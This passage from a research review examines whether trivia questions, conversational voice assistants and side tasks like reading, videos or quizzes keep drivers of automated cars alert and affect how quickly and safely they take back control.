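Older experiments that Mishler and Chen review give some reason to think that the benefit of trivia is real. In simulated manual driving, truck drivers did better with a brief voice task every 15 minutes, and general-knowledge questions and word association also helped on long, monotonous drives. The added tasks that made people worse at watching tended to be continuous and to place demands on memory. These findings support short questions more clearly than longer conversation with an assistant.

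### A question every minute

Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng of North Carolina State University published their two experiments in January 2025. Each involved 24 people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and an eye tracker, and every participant completed six drives in a partially automated car. Two drives had no questions, two had questions about driving, and two had everyday questions. In each drive, the participant had to take control at one point, which the car announced in only some of the drives.

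Each question began with a beep and appeared as text on a screen. The university's press release, Shipman's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer*, gives "Is the vehicle behind you following at a safe distance?" as an example of the driving questions and "Did you eat breakfast this morning?" as an example of the everyday ones. According to Bai's own summary, *Driving engagement in partially automated driving*, the questions arrived about once a minute. That is five or six times as often as Mishler and Chen's.

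In the first experiment, drivers could choose side activities, such as looking at their phones or chatting. When they got driving questions, they took over faster, crashed less often and spent less time on side activities. Announcing the takeover also helped. The second experiment used the same six drives, but the researchers offered participants money for solving difficult anagrams on a phone. Performance was worse throughout, and the questions made almost no difference.

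The effect of the everyday questions is less certain. Shipman writes that even these improved performance in the first experiment, compared with no questions, and quotes Feng's explanation that they kept drivers from getting bored. But the paper's abstract, which appears below the press release, reports improvements only from driving questions and takeover announcements. Bai likewise reports faster reactions and fewer crashes only for driving questions, and says some drivers liked the everyday ones because they were entertaining or kept them awake. Perhaps the everyday questions produced a small improvement that was not statistically reliable. Either way, the claim that they made takeovers safer is much weaker than the same claim about driving questions.

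None of these accounts gives the size of the improvement in seconds or crashes. Each person drove only six times, with one takeover for each combination of question and announcement, so the crash rates in particular are probably based on few events.

### Why road questions helped in one study and not in the other

The experiments differed in so many ways that their results need not contradict each other.

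| | Mishler and Chen | Bai and Feng, first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's job | Press a key when a car crosses the line | Watch the road and take control when necessary |
| Other activities | None | Driver's own choice |
| Questions | Spoken, eight in 45 minutes | Beep and text, about one a minute |
| Announcement of the critical event | Never | In some drives |
| Road questions | No effect | Helped |
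| Everyday questions | Helped | Unclear |

The most important difference is probably what the drivers were otherwise looking at. Mishler and Chen's participants had nothing to do but watch the oncoming lane, so a road question could only move their eyes from one part of the scene to another. A driver in Bai and Feng's first experiment might have been reading her phone. To find out whether the car behind was following at a safe distance, she had to stop reading and check the mirror, which at least got her looking at traffic. By this reasoning, a question about the supervised task is useful when the supervisor's attention has wandered, but may be a nuisance when she is already focused on the task. A chemical plant operator would benefit from being asked about her reactors if she were reading the news, but perhaps not if she were already following a suspicious pressure reading.

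The delivery of the questions could have widened the gap. Mishler and Chen's trivia questions were spoken, so participants' eyes stayed on the road. Bai and Feng's question about breakfast appeared as text, so drivers had to look at a screen to read it, and the question gave them no reason to look at the road afterwards. The everyday questions in the two studies may therefore have had quite different effects on where drivers looked, despite their similar content.

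Other evidence on speech and vision is helpful but limited. Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024), in *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, had 39 people in a simulator respond to electronic road signs, one of which meant that they had to take control. When the car also read the signs aloud, drivers responded correctly 158 metres before the sign on average, compared with 67 metres with the written sign alone, a difference of about three seconds at the speed limit of 110 km/h. They also made slightly fewer mistakes.

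Part of this advantage came from starting the recording before the sign was legible. The advantage also did not clearly carry over to the rest of the drive. People reacted no faster to the brake lights of the car ahead in the drive with spoken messages than in the drive without them. Those who had the messages in their first drive reacted faster in both drives than those who started without them, which the researchers interpret as lasting alertness. But the two groups had already differed in their tendency to let their minds wander. Only the car's speed was automated, so all the drivers were still steering.

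Speech can evidently inform a driver about the road without taking her eyes off it. She can hear that the speed limit has changed without checking anything, but a question requires her to check. An assistant should probably use statements to inform an attentive driver and questions to bring back a distracted one.

The two studies also measured different parts of takeover readiness. Mishler and Chen measured whether drivers noticed one kind of hazard, which always appeared in the same lane, and knowing the speed limit didn't help with that. Bai and Feng's drivers had to take control of the car, and a driver who has just checked the distance to the car behind can use that information if she then has to brake. The driving questions could have helped by improving situation awareness even if they didn't improve vigilance.

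When a failure is announced, a question helps mainly because the driver has recently looked at the traffic and can better decide what to do. When a failure is silent, the question also has to leave her attentive enough to notice it. Bai and Feng's design could show which benefit is larger, but the abstract reports only that questions and announcements each helped. The drives without an announcement matter more for an assistant in a Level 2 car.

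Even in those drives, asking a question once a minute protects only partly against inattention. A driver who glances up to answer and then goes back to her phone can still be looking down for most of the minute. She may also learn how little she needs to look at the road to answer. Over a month of driving with Tesla's Autopilot, 14 people who were new to partial automation learned to respond faster to its attention reminders, but also learned when they could do other things without triggering one. Speed limits rarely change, so a driver who is repeatedly asked about them could soon answer from memory.

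A single experiment could settle much of this. It would ask drivers both kinds of question aloud, give half of the drivers a phone, and have some hazards appear while drivers were answering. Proskurin and Greenlee (2025), in *Examining Driver Attention in Automated Vehicles*, propose a related test of how push notifications on a car's console affect how well drivers detect hazards. They expect the notifications to make drivers slower and less vigilant, but the proposal contains no results.

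### When the other task pays

The anagrams in Bai and Feng's second experiment were both difficult and paid, so the experiment cannot show which of the two made the questions useless. A hard puzzle may leave too little attention for anything else, whether or not it is paid. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to give everyone the same anagrams and pay only half the participants. The two experiments also used different people, though it would be hard for that alone to explain the difference in how much the questions helped.

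There is still good reason to suspect that the payment played a part. Drivers who choose their own activity can put it down whenever the road looks busy and lose only a moment of entertainment. Drivers paid to solve anagrams earn nothing while they check a mirror. A driver can then answer the question about the car behind as quickly as possible and return to her puzzle without taking in much of what she saw, which leaves her no more ready to take over than before.

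An assistant can create the same incentive without paying anybody, for instance by awarding points, counting a streak or showing a nearly full progress bar. Ordinary work also has its own rewards. A commuter who clears her inbox on the motorway can start her evening earlier, and a control room operator who finishes the maintenance paperwork on shift doesn't have to stay late. An employer who pays drivers for each report they complete during automated stretches would come closest to the anagram experiment.

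An assistant should not offer a driver an absorbing, rewarded task and count on road questions to make up for it, because that combination failed in Bai and Feng's simulator. Letting the driver decide when the task has become too absorbing is not a reliable safeguard either. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving systems recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving, yet overestimated their awareness and their readiness to respond. A driver who is close to earning another payment for solving anagrams has an additional motive to believe that she is ready.

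If an assistant uses rewards at all, it would make more sense to reward the watching, as Esterman and Rothlein did with some success. Bai similarly asks whether designers could turn the prompts into a game as engaging as the tasks they compete with.

Such a game would need careful scoring. Drivers who earned points for correct answers about speed limits would learn to look for speed signs, and Mishler and Chen's participants missed as many hazards when they were asked questions about the road as when they were asked none, even though they weren't rewarded for their answers. Points for noticing real hazards would be a better incentive, but most drives would have almost no hazards to score.

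## Conversation with a voice assistant in an automated car

A conversation can occupy a driver for minutes, while answering one question takes a few seconds. It may therefore keep her awake for longer, but it may also still be going on when she has to take over driving. Researchers began to study this before any assistant could hold a real conversation, so in an early experiment an actor played the assistant.

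### An actor as the assistant

In *Driven to Discussion*, Large, Burnett and colleagues told drivers in a University of Nottingham simulator that a major carmaker was developing a talking assistant called Vid. In fact, a professional actor in a nearby room voiced Vid in a slightly computerised tone while a colleague looked up facts and music for him. All the drivers were surprised when they found out.

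Each person made two 30-minute drives in the afternoon, one with Vid and one without. Vid brought up a meeting in the driver's calendar, milk to buy on the way home, or congestion ahead. Drivers could also start conversations. The abstract gives 20 participants, but the methods section gives 23, which matches the number who answered the final question.

Drivers in the experiment drove a non-automated car behind another car on a quiet motorway at 68 mph, doing all the steering and braking themselves. The experiment therefore shows how conversation affects a bored driver who is already in control, which is an easier position than having to take control back.

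On a scale from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (about to fall asleep), drivers rated their sleepiness at 3.9 after driving alone and 2.9 after driving with Vid. They also kept a steadier position in the lane with Vid, and their pupils were wider, a sign of higher arousal. But their blinking and heart-rate variability did not differ between the drives, and the drivers reported feeling less happy after driving with Vid.

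Late in the second drive, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a car parked on the hard shoulder. Drivers who had been talking to Vid lifted their foot from the accelerator an average of 559 feet before the parked car, when they were more than five seconds away. Those who had been driving alone did so, on average, after they had passed it. That would be a large benefit, but each average comes from only about 11 people, and the researchers considered the groups too small for a statistical test.

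They had also faked a lost signal beforehand so that nobody would be talking to Vid when the pedestrian appeared. The result therefore shows how a conversation affects a driver afterwards, but not how she would react during one.

### The same idea in a car that drives itself

For *Exploring the effectiveness of a digital Voice Assistant to maintain driver alertness*, Mahajan, Large and colleagues used the same simulator to represent a Level 3 car. Twenty-four people each made two drives, with about 25 minutes of automated driving in each. In one drive, an assistant started a new exchange at least every three minutes, and most exchanges lasted 30 to 60 seconds. An experimenter played its lines from recordings. The assistant talked mainly about the traffic and the road, such as the speed limit or a service station ahead, but also offered music and calendar reminders.

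Towards the end, the car prompted the driver to take over. The researchers counted the takeover as complete when she had her hands on the wheel, her feet on the pedals and her eyes on the road.

| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness just before the request (1 to 9) | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Drivers who nodded off | 6 | 0 |
| Workload (6 to 126) | 35.5 | 41.0 |
| Time to put hands on the wheel | 3.2 s | 2.7 s |
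| Time to put feet on the pedals | 2.1 s | 2.8 s |
| Takeover time | 3.5 s | 3.3 s |

The assistant clearly kept people awake, since six people nodded off without it and none did with it. The sleepiness ratings are somewhat unreliable because drivers gave them from memory at the end of the drive.

Takeover time hardly changed, and the 0.2-second difference could easily be chance (p = 0.748). Drivers with the assistant put their hands on the wheel sooner but took longer to reach the pedals. The researchers suggest that sleepy drivers braked by instinct, while those with the assistant knew what was coming and took their time. That makes sense, because the assistant had told them a few minutes earlier about a pedestrian crossing and a new speed limit. Any advantage could therefore come from the warning rather than the conversation.

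The takeover was not very demanding either. Drivers could pass roadworks beside the lane without changing lanes, and then came to a red light. They stopped at the light with or without the assistant, and the researchers did not analyse how they drove after that. The experiment could hardly have shown that conversation improves anything about a takeover except its speed, and on average drivers were no faster with the assistant.

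The assistant's effect on where people looked is better supported. Over about a minute around the takeover, drivers with the assistant glanced more often at the road ahead, the traffic light and roadside objects. Talk about the road may have prompted them to check it, much as questions about driving did in Bai and Feng's simulator. But the assistant also talked about music and appointments, and no group heard only those topics, so it is unclear how much the subject mattered.

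### Where the 39 percent comes from

A later paper, *Small Talk, Big Impact* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025), reports that people with the assistant were 39 percent more likely to complete a successful takeover, and attributes this to a follow-up study. The figure actually comes from a second paper about the 24 people in this experiment, *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant*, and refers to the speed of takeovers, not their success. That paper's abstract is easy to misread because it describes a 39 percent increase in the "likelihood of making a timely takeover".

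The paper fits a statistical model to the logarithm of takeover time. Leaving out the other terms, it is

ln(takeover time) = … − 0.5 × A

where A is 1 with the assistant and 0 without it. Since e to the power of −0.5 is about 0.61, the model estimates that the assistant makes takeover time 39 percent shorter when everything else in the model stays the same.

"Everything else" includes the share of time a driver spent looking at the road, the outside mirrors, the speedometer and traffic signs. The model therefore compares drivers with and without the assistant as if they had looked at each of these for the same share of the time. In fact, people looked at the speedometer and signs less when they had the assistant, and the model associates less time on either with a slower takeover. Using each drive's average gaze in the model reduces the assistant's estimated advantage to roughly 18 percent.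 The plain averages of 3.5 and 3.3 seconds differ by 6 percent.

The 39 percent estimate is also imprecise. The model has 12 parameters fitted to data from 24 people, and the estimate's standard error gives a range of about 10 to 59 percent. The plain averages are a better guide to the assistant's effect on these drivers as a group, and they show no reliable improvement in takeover time.

### Zoe on the test track

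Language models have made the actor and the recordings unnecessary. Cockram and colleagues built an assistant called Zoe on OpenAI's GPT-4 and tested it in a prototype car that drove itself around a closed rural track in Australia. A safety driver sat beside each of the 40 participants, whose average age was 57.

Participants watched video clips for about half an hour while the car drove. The safety driver then switched the videos off, and participants had nothing to do while the car made seven three-minute laps. The exception was the sixth lap, when Zoe talked with 25 of them for two minutes through headphones that let them hear other sounds. The other 15 had no conversation. All 40 rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 at three points.

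| | Before the drive | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Zoe (25 people) | 3.16 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Without Zoe (15 people, same points in the drive) | 3.13 | 4.07 | 4.67 |

Sleepiness changed in opposite directions in the two groups, and the difference between the changes was statistically significant (p = 0.006). After two minutes of talk, people felt almost as awake as they had at the start. But they had not been very sleepy to begin with, since 4.52 is slightly below the middle of the scale, and Mahajan's drivers had reached 6.8 without an assistant.

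The ratings may also exaggerate the effect. The researchers had told everyone that an assistant might start a conversation, and people who have just talked to a device that asks whether they feel alert can easily guess what answer the researchers want. The group without Zoe had no interruptions at all, so a song or a few words from the safety driver might have worked just as well. In St. John and Risser's experiment, a ring tone reduced misses as much as a mental task did.

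Video from inside the car partly supports the ratings. People who talked with Zoe fidgeted less and looked around more, and some laughed or joked. Some yawning and slow blinking continued. The cameras filmed from the side and the study used no eye tracker, so it is hard to know whether people took in anything useful when they looked around.

In interviews afterwards, almost everyone described Zoe as good at waking a driver up. But people in the comparison group had seen Zoe only in a demonstration after the drive, so they were judging the idea without having driven with it. Some of the complaints that Zoe was distracting also came from this group. One man worried that drivers would take their eyes off the road to answer a question about what they could see. People who distrusted the car, and were already watching it closely, also tended to find Zoe distracting. This fits the experiments with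 short questions, where a prompt seemed to help most when attention had wandered.

One participant touched the steering wheel when Zoe first spoke, then relaxed on realising it was not a takeover request. The reaction was harmless, and even reassuring, but a driver who hears the same kind of voice every few minutes may learn to ignore it. A chatting assistant should probably sound nothing like the takeover signal.

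On the last lap, the car asked everyone to take over because of an event that required a lane change, but Cockram and colleagues left the takeover results out of their analysis. Their study therefore shows that people felt more alert after talking to Zoe, but it doesn't show that they were more prepared to drive.

### Zoe's rules

The researchers gave Zoe instructions meant to keep the conversation from becoming a hazard:

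- Tasks should take seconds rather than minutes, and the driver should always have an easy way out.
- The conversation should be about the drive, for instance signs, wildlife near the track or whatever the driver can see.
- Zoe should pause if the driver seems busy, and should never assume that she has answered.
- It should regularly remind her that the road comes first, and stop at once if it becomes a distraction.
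- Games and trivia should be optional.

The rules are sensible, but Zoe had little ability to follow the ones about pausing and stopping. It ran as a phone app that started conversations at a set time or place, and after that it apparently relied only on the driver's voice. A driver who falls silent might be watching a kangaroo at the roadside, thinking about her answer or falling asleep, and these call for different responses. Cockram and colleagues conclude that an assistant should adapt its timing to the driver, possibly with help from a system that monitors her. A camera would at least show whether her eyes were open, though monitoring systems also make plenty of mistakes.

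Zoe couldn't see the road either. It could ask what was around the car but couldn't check the answer, so a driver could have answered without looking up. One participant said the conversation would be more enjoyable if the assistant seemed to see what he saw.

Some people wanted Zoe to break its rules. One was annoyed that it wouldn't discuss American politics, and another asked for a word game. Others wanted it to talk less, for example for only two or three minutes every 20 minutes. The researchers propose letting drivers choose between a safety-only mode and modes with more company or entertainment. Several people said they would switch the assistant off, and offering this choice might prevent that. However, the study tested only the restrained version, and a lively argument about politics might keep a driver distracted when the car needed attention.

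The track's poor network also made Zoe respond late at times, and one driver had to ask whether Zoe was still there. Wondering what has happened to the assistant takes a driver's attention off the road.

### Talking, listening and tone of voice

If the aim is only to keep someone awake, making them speak seems to help. Zhang, Carsten and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Adopting Voice Assistants Countermeasures on Alerting Drowsy Drivers Across Age* (2025) with 29 men who drove a simulated car by hand over five weeks. The voice assistant did nothing, played speech that was meaningless to them, played speech they could follow, had them repeat words aloud, or asked them questions. Average sleepiness was 8.0 with no assistance, 6.3 when they repeated words and 5.3 when they answered questions. These were the two most effective methods for both younger and middle-aged men.

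Mahajan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since drivers who talked a lot to their assistant were no more alert than those who mostly listened. But those drivers chose how much to say, and the sleepiest may have talked more to stay awake. Zhang and colleagues assigned the activities, so their result is better evidence that speaking affects alertness, although their participants were steering. Speaking probably interferes little with steering, but a driver who takes over from an automated car must also work out the traffic situation from scratch, and thinking about a demanding answer could interfere with that.

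The topic of conversation also matters. Mahajan and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Saxby and two colleagues in which drivers spent 30 seconds on the phone talking about their own experience of a crash. The conversation distressed them, and they drove worse after taking over from the automation. This suggests a risk in assistants that pursue whatever topic gets the strongest response.

Assistants built on language models can converse less stiffly than scripted ones. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) compared a ChatGPT-based assistant with a scripted one and with no assistant, in a simulator that 40 people drove by hand. Drivers accelerated, braked and kept their lane most steadily with ChatGPT, and found it more competent than the scripted assistant. The study doesn't show how conversation affects someone whose car is doing the steering, but it suggests that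 free conversation need not disrupt easy driving.

People do not always prefer the assistant that keeps them best informed. In *Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance*, 24 young drivers used a simulated Level 3 car whose assistant announced events on the road. The assistant was either curt ("Exit ahead") or friendlier ("We are entering a new road"), and each version was presented as a voice alone or as a small humanoid robot. Drivers did not have to answer, so the experiment tested the assistant's manner of speaking rather than true conversation.

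All four versions used the same words to request a takeover, and average takeover times ranged only from 1.40 to 1.46 seconds. Drivers with the friendlier assistant kept their lane more steadily after taking over at roadworks, and made gentler sideways movements in the other takeovers, which involved fog, a tunnel or a pedestrian. But they knew less about the traffic when the researchers paused the simulation to ask about it. The researchers suspect that these drivers relied on the pleasant voice to tell them what they needed to know and watched the traffic less.

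The robot, by contrast, attracted more distracting glances, and most people preferred to do without it, but they scored better on the questions about traffic. A company that chose its assistant by customer ratings would have picked the friendly voice and might never have noticed the loss of situation awareness. The steadier driving suggests that this loss may matter little in most takeovers at Level 3, but it could be serious at Level 2, where the driver has to notice a failure without a warning from the car.

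### After the conversation stops

Cockram and colleagues did not establish how long the effect of a conversation lasts before the driver gets tired again, because their participants rated their sleepiness within a few minutes of talking to Zoe and the study ended soon afterwards. Large and colleagues took ratings only before and after each drive.

Mahajan and colleagues came closest to measuring whether the benefit lasts. Their drivers also rated how sleepy they had felt after taking over and driving by hand for five minutes. The ratings averaged 3.8 in the drive with the assistant and 5.4 in the drive without it. Some benefit may therefore have lasted at least that long, but these ratings too came from memory, and the drivers had been steering in the meantime, which tends to wake people up. The effect might fade sooner in a car that kept driving itself. The researchers expect it to be temporary.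 One participant felt alert only while the assistant was talking and became drowsier afterwards, having come to depend on it.

Because takeover requests are often unpredictable, an assistant whose effect wore off within minutes would have to keep starting conversations throughout the journey. The more it talked, the more often a request would interrupt the driver mid-sentence. These experiments avoided that situation. Large and colleagues stopped Vid before the pedestrian appeared, Mahajan's assistant started nothing new in the last minute before the request, and Zoe had finished talking by the final lap.

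Unlike a caller on the phone, an assistant can stop talking the moment the car requests a takeover, but the driver may take longer to stop thinking about the conversation. To measure this, researchers would have to stage takeovers during conversations and at several intervals afterwards, and score how drivers handle the car as well as how quickly they take the wheel.

A sleepiness rating is a poor substitute for such a test, because conversation can keep a person's mind active without keeping it on the job. The pilots of Northwest flight 188 were awake and absorbed in conversation when they flew past Minneapolis.

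Conversation can also hide a lack of sleep. Large and colleagues warn in *Stimulating Conversation*, a conference paper on the experiment with Vid, that people often overestimate their alertness, and that someone who feels fine in stimulating company may still be badly short of sleep.

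## Quizzes, videos and reading before a takeover request

A driver talking to a voice assistant still has her eyes and hands free, but a film occupies her eyes and a paperback occupies both. At Level 3 she may watch or read, within the limits of traffic rules, because the car is supposed to alert her in time to take over. She then has a few seconds to put down the book and start driving safely. On a long, dull journey, though, she might take even longer if she had been doing nothing.

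### From the request to safe control

Suppose the car sounds a chime because the lane markings end at roadworks. The driver has to notice the chime, stop reading, put the book down and look at the road. Then she must work out where the other cars are, choose between braking and changing lanes, and act. Some of these steps overlap, since she can look up while putting the book down, so a delay in one step does not always delay the whole takeover.

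Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on this sequence. The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the car can no longer cope. They call whatever remains of it once the driver has taken over the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

At 120 km/h, a car covers about 33 metres every second. Many experiments give the driver seven seconds to take over, so a request to take over before roadworks comes about 233 metres ahead of them. A driver who takes over in 2.7 seconds has 4.3 seconds, or 143 metres, left to respond to the roadworks. A driver who needs more than seven seconds, perhaps because she is putting a book away, reaches them before she has taken over.

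Different tasks lengthen different steps. The table gives examples from a review by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*.

| Step | What the driver was doing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | A visual task, with a request that was only visual | Time by which 95% of drivers had responded rose from 5.6 to 20.1 s |
| Stop the task | Texting for pay, with a few characters left to type | Drivers carried on with about 70% of the tasks |
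| Look up | Tetris on a mounted tablet, compared with an audiobook | First look at the road about 2 s later |
| Turn to face forward | Searching a bag on the back seat | Takeover in 5.1 s, compared with 3 to 3.6 s for people who had not turned round |
| Free the hands | Reading a magazine, compared with Tetris on a mounted screen | Takeover in 5.0 s, compared with 3.5 s |
| Understand and decide | A spoken guessing game, compared with no task | No significant change in time or quality |
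| Steer or brake | Reading on a tablet held in the hand, compared with a mounted one | Steering in 2.8 s, compared with 2.25 s; braking in 3.1 s, compared with 2.9 s |

The Tetris players looked at the road about two seconds later than the people listening to an audiobook, but the two groups did not differ significantly in when they touched the wheel or switched off the automation. The players therefore had less time to look at the road before they took over. This did no obvious harm in the experiment's easy situations, but it could matter if there were a van in the next lane.

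Other experiments in the review found more direct signs of this problem. When people watched videos or read news on a car's central display, they took over as quickly as people with no task but steered less well afterwards. In another experiment, people doing a visual search task took over no more slowly than people doing a demanding memory task or no task, but they had more collisions.

The effect of mental effort is less clear. A demanding task can keep a driver from thinking about the traffic, but it can also keep her alert, and these effects may cancel out. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, a phone conversation shortened average takeover times by up to 0.16 seconds or lengthened them by up to 0.38 seconds, depending on the driver's age and the traffic. Heavy traffic added about a second compared with light traffic in the same experiment. In another experiment, people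 responded to all seven kinds of takeover request slightly faster after a video than after a phone call, although the video had occupied their eyes.

### Delays in seconds and metres

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) contains the largest collection of takeover times. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, most of them in simulators. Across 520 experimental conditions, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

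The table shows what happened when studies changed one condition and kept the others the same. The distances are for 120 km/h.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s longer | 44 m |
| Visual task with hands free, compared with no task | 0.29 s longer | 10 m |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and no task* | 1.19 s longer | 40 m |
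| Long time budget, compared with a short one | 1.35 s longer | 45 m |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter | 33 m |
| Takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s shorter | 19 m |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual one only* | 1.41 s shorter | 47 m |

*From five or fewer studies.

Holding something delayed people far more than looking at something did. An assistant therefore has good reason to show a quiz on a mounted screen or read it aloud instead of sending it to the driver's phone.

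The delay also depends on how urgent the takeover is. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. Leaving out the other terms, it is

ln(takeover time) = … + 0.098 × V + 0.231 × H

where V is 1 if the task is visual and H is 1 if the driver is holding a device. Since e to the power of 0.231 is about 1.26, a handheld device makes the takeover 26 percent longer, whatever its length would otherwise have been. In an urgent situation, the model predicts 2.15 seconds with a mounted visual task and 2.71 with a handheld one. When there is no hurry, the same device costs about 0.9 seconds, because everything takes longer.

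Even the smaller delay can be serious. A car at 120 km/h travels about 19 metres in 0.56 seconds. Suppose two drivers brake from that speed at 7 metres per second squared, but the one with the phone starts braking 19 metres later. That driver is still doing nearly 60 km/h at the point where the other stopped. This assumes that the car does not slow down by itself while it waits for the driver, though many Level 3 systems could do so.

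Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time, probably because they used some of it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to give drivers enough time rather than aim for the fastest possible takeover.

Average takeover times are also a poor guide to crash risk, which depends on the slowest drivers. Times varied much more in conditions with longer averages (the correlation was 0.82), so a handheld device probably delays the slowest takeovers by more than the average of 1.33 seconds. The averages also usually left out people who failed to respond at all.

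A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), sorted tasks by whether they made visual, auditory, manual or mental demands. Tasks that were both visual and mental lengthened takeovers, and tasks that also occupied the hands lengthened them more. This agrees with the earlier results. Most of the other factors the researchers tested to explain why studies differ had no significant effect.

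### Taking over as a switch between tasks

At Level 2, a driver with a side activity does two things at once, while at Level 3 she switches from one to the other. Shi and Bengler (2022) argue in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance* that theories of task switching should therefore predict takeovers better than theories of divided attention.

In the theory they use, a person who switches tasks has to replace the old goal with the new one, activate a new set of rules, perceive the situation and respond to it. Some of this can happen before the takeover request. Someone listening to music can already see the road, which gives her a head start over someone playing Tetris. But Tetris is like driving in that both involve tracking moving shapes and reacting to them. Switching between similar tasks should be easier, which would partly make up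 for the late start.

Shi and Bengler tested these ideas by combining studies of Level 3 driving. They report differences in takeover time as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual times.

- Doing an active task, compared with monitoring, lengthened takeovers by d = 0.66.
- Having to put something away lengthened them by 0.63.
- A visual task lengthened them by 0.33 compared with a non-visual one.
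- Dissimilarity between the task and driving lengthened them by 0.10.

Individual takeover times in the experiments that Liang and colleagues list often have a spread of about one second. With that spread, having to put something away would add about 0.6 seconds to a takeover, in which a car at 120 km/h would travel about 21 metres. An unfamiliar kind of thinking would add only about three metres. The mental side of the theory therefore has some support, but in practice it matters little compared with where the driver's hands and eyes are. A spoken trivia question uses memory in a way that driving does not, but this alone should hardly slow the driver down.

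The first of these results doesn't rule out giving drivers something to do, because it concerns only speed and compares people who were busy with people who were watching. A Level 3 driver with no task might be asleep instead of watching.

In *Non-driving related tasks’ effects on takeover and manual driving behavior* (2022), Shi and Bengler then tested the theory in a real car. Thirty-six members of the public sat at the wheel on a German test track. The car seemed to drive itself through a traffic jam at up to 60 km/h, but an experimenter was steering from behind a tinted window. After about 15 minutes of each activity, the car signalled them to take over by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

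| Activity | Average takeover time | Takeovers longer than 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 5.7 s | 2 of 30 |
| Reading a text and typing a summary | 6.8 s | 2 of 33 |
| Watching a nature documentary | 7.0 s | 4 of 31 |

People took over fastest after playing Tetris, as the theory predicted. But they played it on a tablet and did the other two activities on a laptop, so they may have been slower after those only because the laptop took longer to put away. The experiment also had no condition without a task, so it cannot show how much any of the activities slowed people down.

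People did not brake, accelerate or swerve significantly harder after one activity than after another, but the recordings show some alarming takeovers. After the last request, the car in front pulled aside to reveal an inflatable car in the lane. A 27-year-old student had been typing with the seat pushed back. The student put the laptop away and took over in 6.2 seconds, but then could not reach the pedals. The student pulled the seat forward with one hand while steering around the obstacle with the other, without checking a mirror.

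Of the 28 people whose videos were clear enough to analyse, 46 percent did something of this kind at least once, such as adjusting the seat or switching off the cabin light after taking control, or swerving without looking at the next lane. Measuring takeover time only up to the button press leaves out these behaviours. An assistant could ask the driver to adjust the seat and lights before the film starts, or decline to start it until she has.

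### Fifty minutes with a quiz

Most takeover experiments are too short for boredom to impair drivers much. Oliver Jarosch and two colleagues ran a longer one, in which 73 people rode in a simulated Level 3 car for 50 minutes while doing either an engaging quiz or a monotonous monitoring task. The car then issued a takeover request because a crashed vehicle was blocking the lane.

People who had been doing the quiz looked at the road after 0.85 seconds and braked after 1.71 seconds. Those who had been doing the monotonous task looked after 1.18 seconds and braked after 2.33 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in the extra 0.62 seconds they took to brake. Only about half of that delay came from looking up late. They also took longer to brake once they were looking, which suggests that they were slower to understand or decide.

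Four of them hit the crashed vehicle, compared with two people from the quiz group. These numbers are too small to show a difference in safety. In an earlier experiment with the same tasks, Jarosch's team found that after 25 minutes there was no difference in takeover times or in how people drove. The benefit may therefore appear only on long journeys, although different people took part in the two experiments.

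The researchers concluded that the tasks affected the drivers' state. But *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) reports that the quiz made no difference to how sleepy people said they felt. Mahajan and colleagues found the reverse with their voice assistant, which kept people awake but did not make takeovers reliably faster.

Both groups had a task on a touchscreen, so the experiment shows that a dull task is worse than an interesting one, but not that a quiz is better than no task. If an assistant fills the time with paperwork, such as copying figures from one form to another, that work may be closer to the monitoring task than to the quiz.

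### Trivia and phone calls

*Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* did include people with nothing extra to do. Its 180 participants, all students, drove a simulator for 45 minutes. A third steered and controlled their speed throughout, a third had automatic speed control, and a third had a car that drove itself for the first 40 minutes. In each group, some answered spoken trivia questions, some talked on a hands-free phone about a narrow escape they had once had, and some did neither. The trivia and the calls filled two ten-minute periods, the second ending just as everyone returned to manual driving. Two minutes later, a van pulled out in front of them.

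Both activities made people less tired. They also helped people stay steadier in the lane, but the researchers measured this only during the activities and only in drivers who were steering. Neither activity made people brake sooner for the van. Automation made them brake later whether or not they had talked, and 13 of the 60 people with full automation never braked, compared with 3 of the 60 manual drivers.

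The van may have been too hard a test to reveal a modest gain in alertness, since 118 of the 180 drivers crashed into it. If it wasn't, any benefit for emergency braking either faded within two minutes of the activities ending or never existed.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had different results. Texting or talking during the automated part of a drive prevented slower braking after the takeover, but people still became less engaged with driving. The researchers suggest that the effects depend on how and when people are given the extra work, which is plausible but gives designers little guidance.

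Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*, had people drive a simulator by hand, ride in automated mode while doing an "N-back" memory task, and ride for 50 minutes with nothing to do. In an N-back task, people see or hear a series of items and say whether each one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. Fatigue was significantly higher after the 50 minutes without a task than in either of the other conditions. Four in five people showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake.

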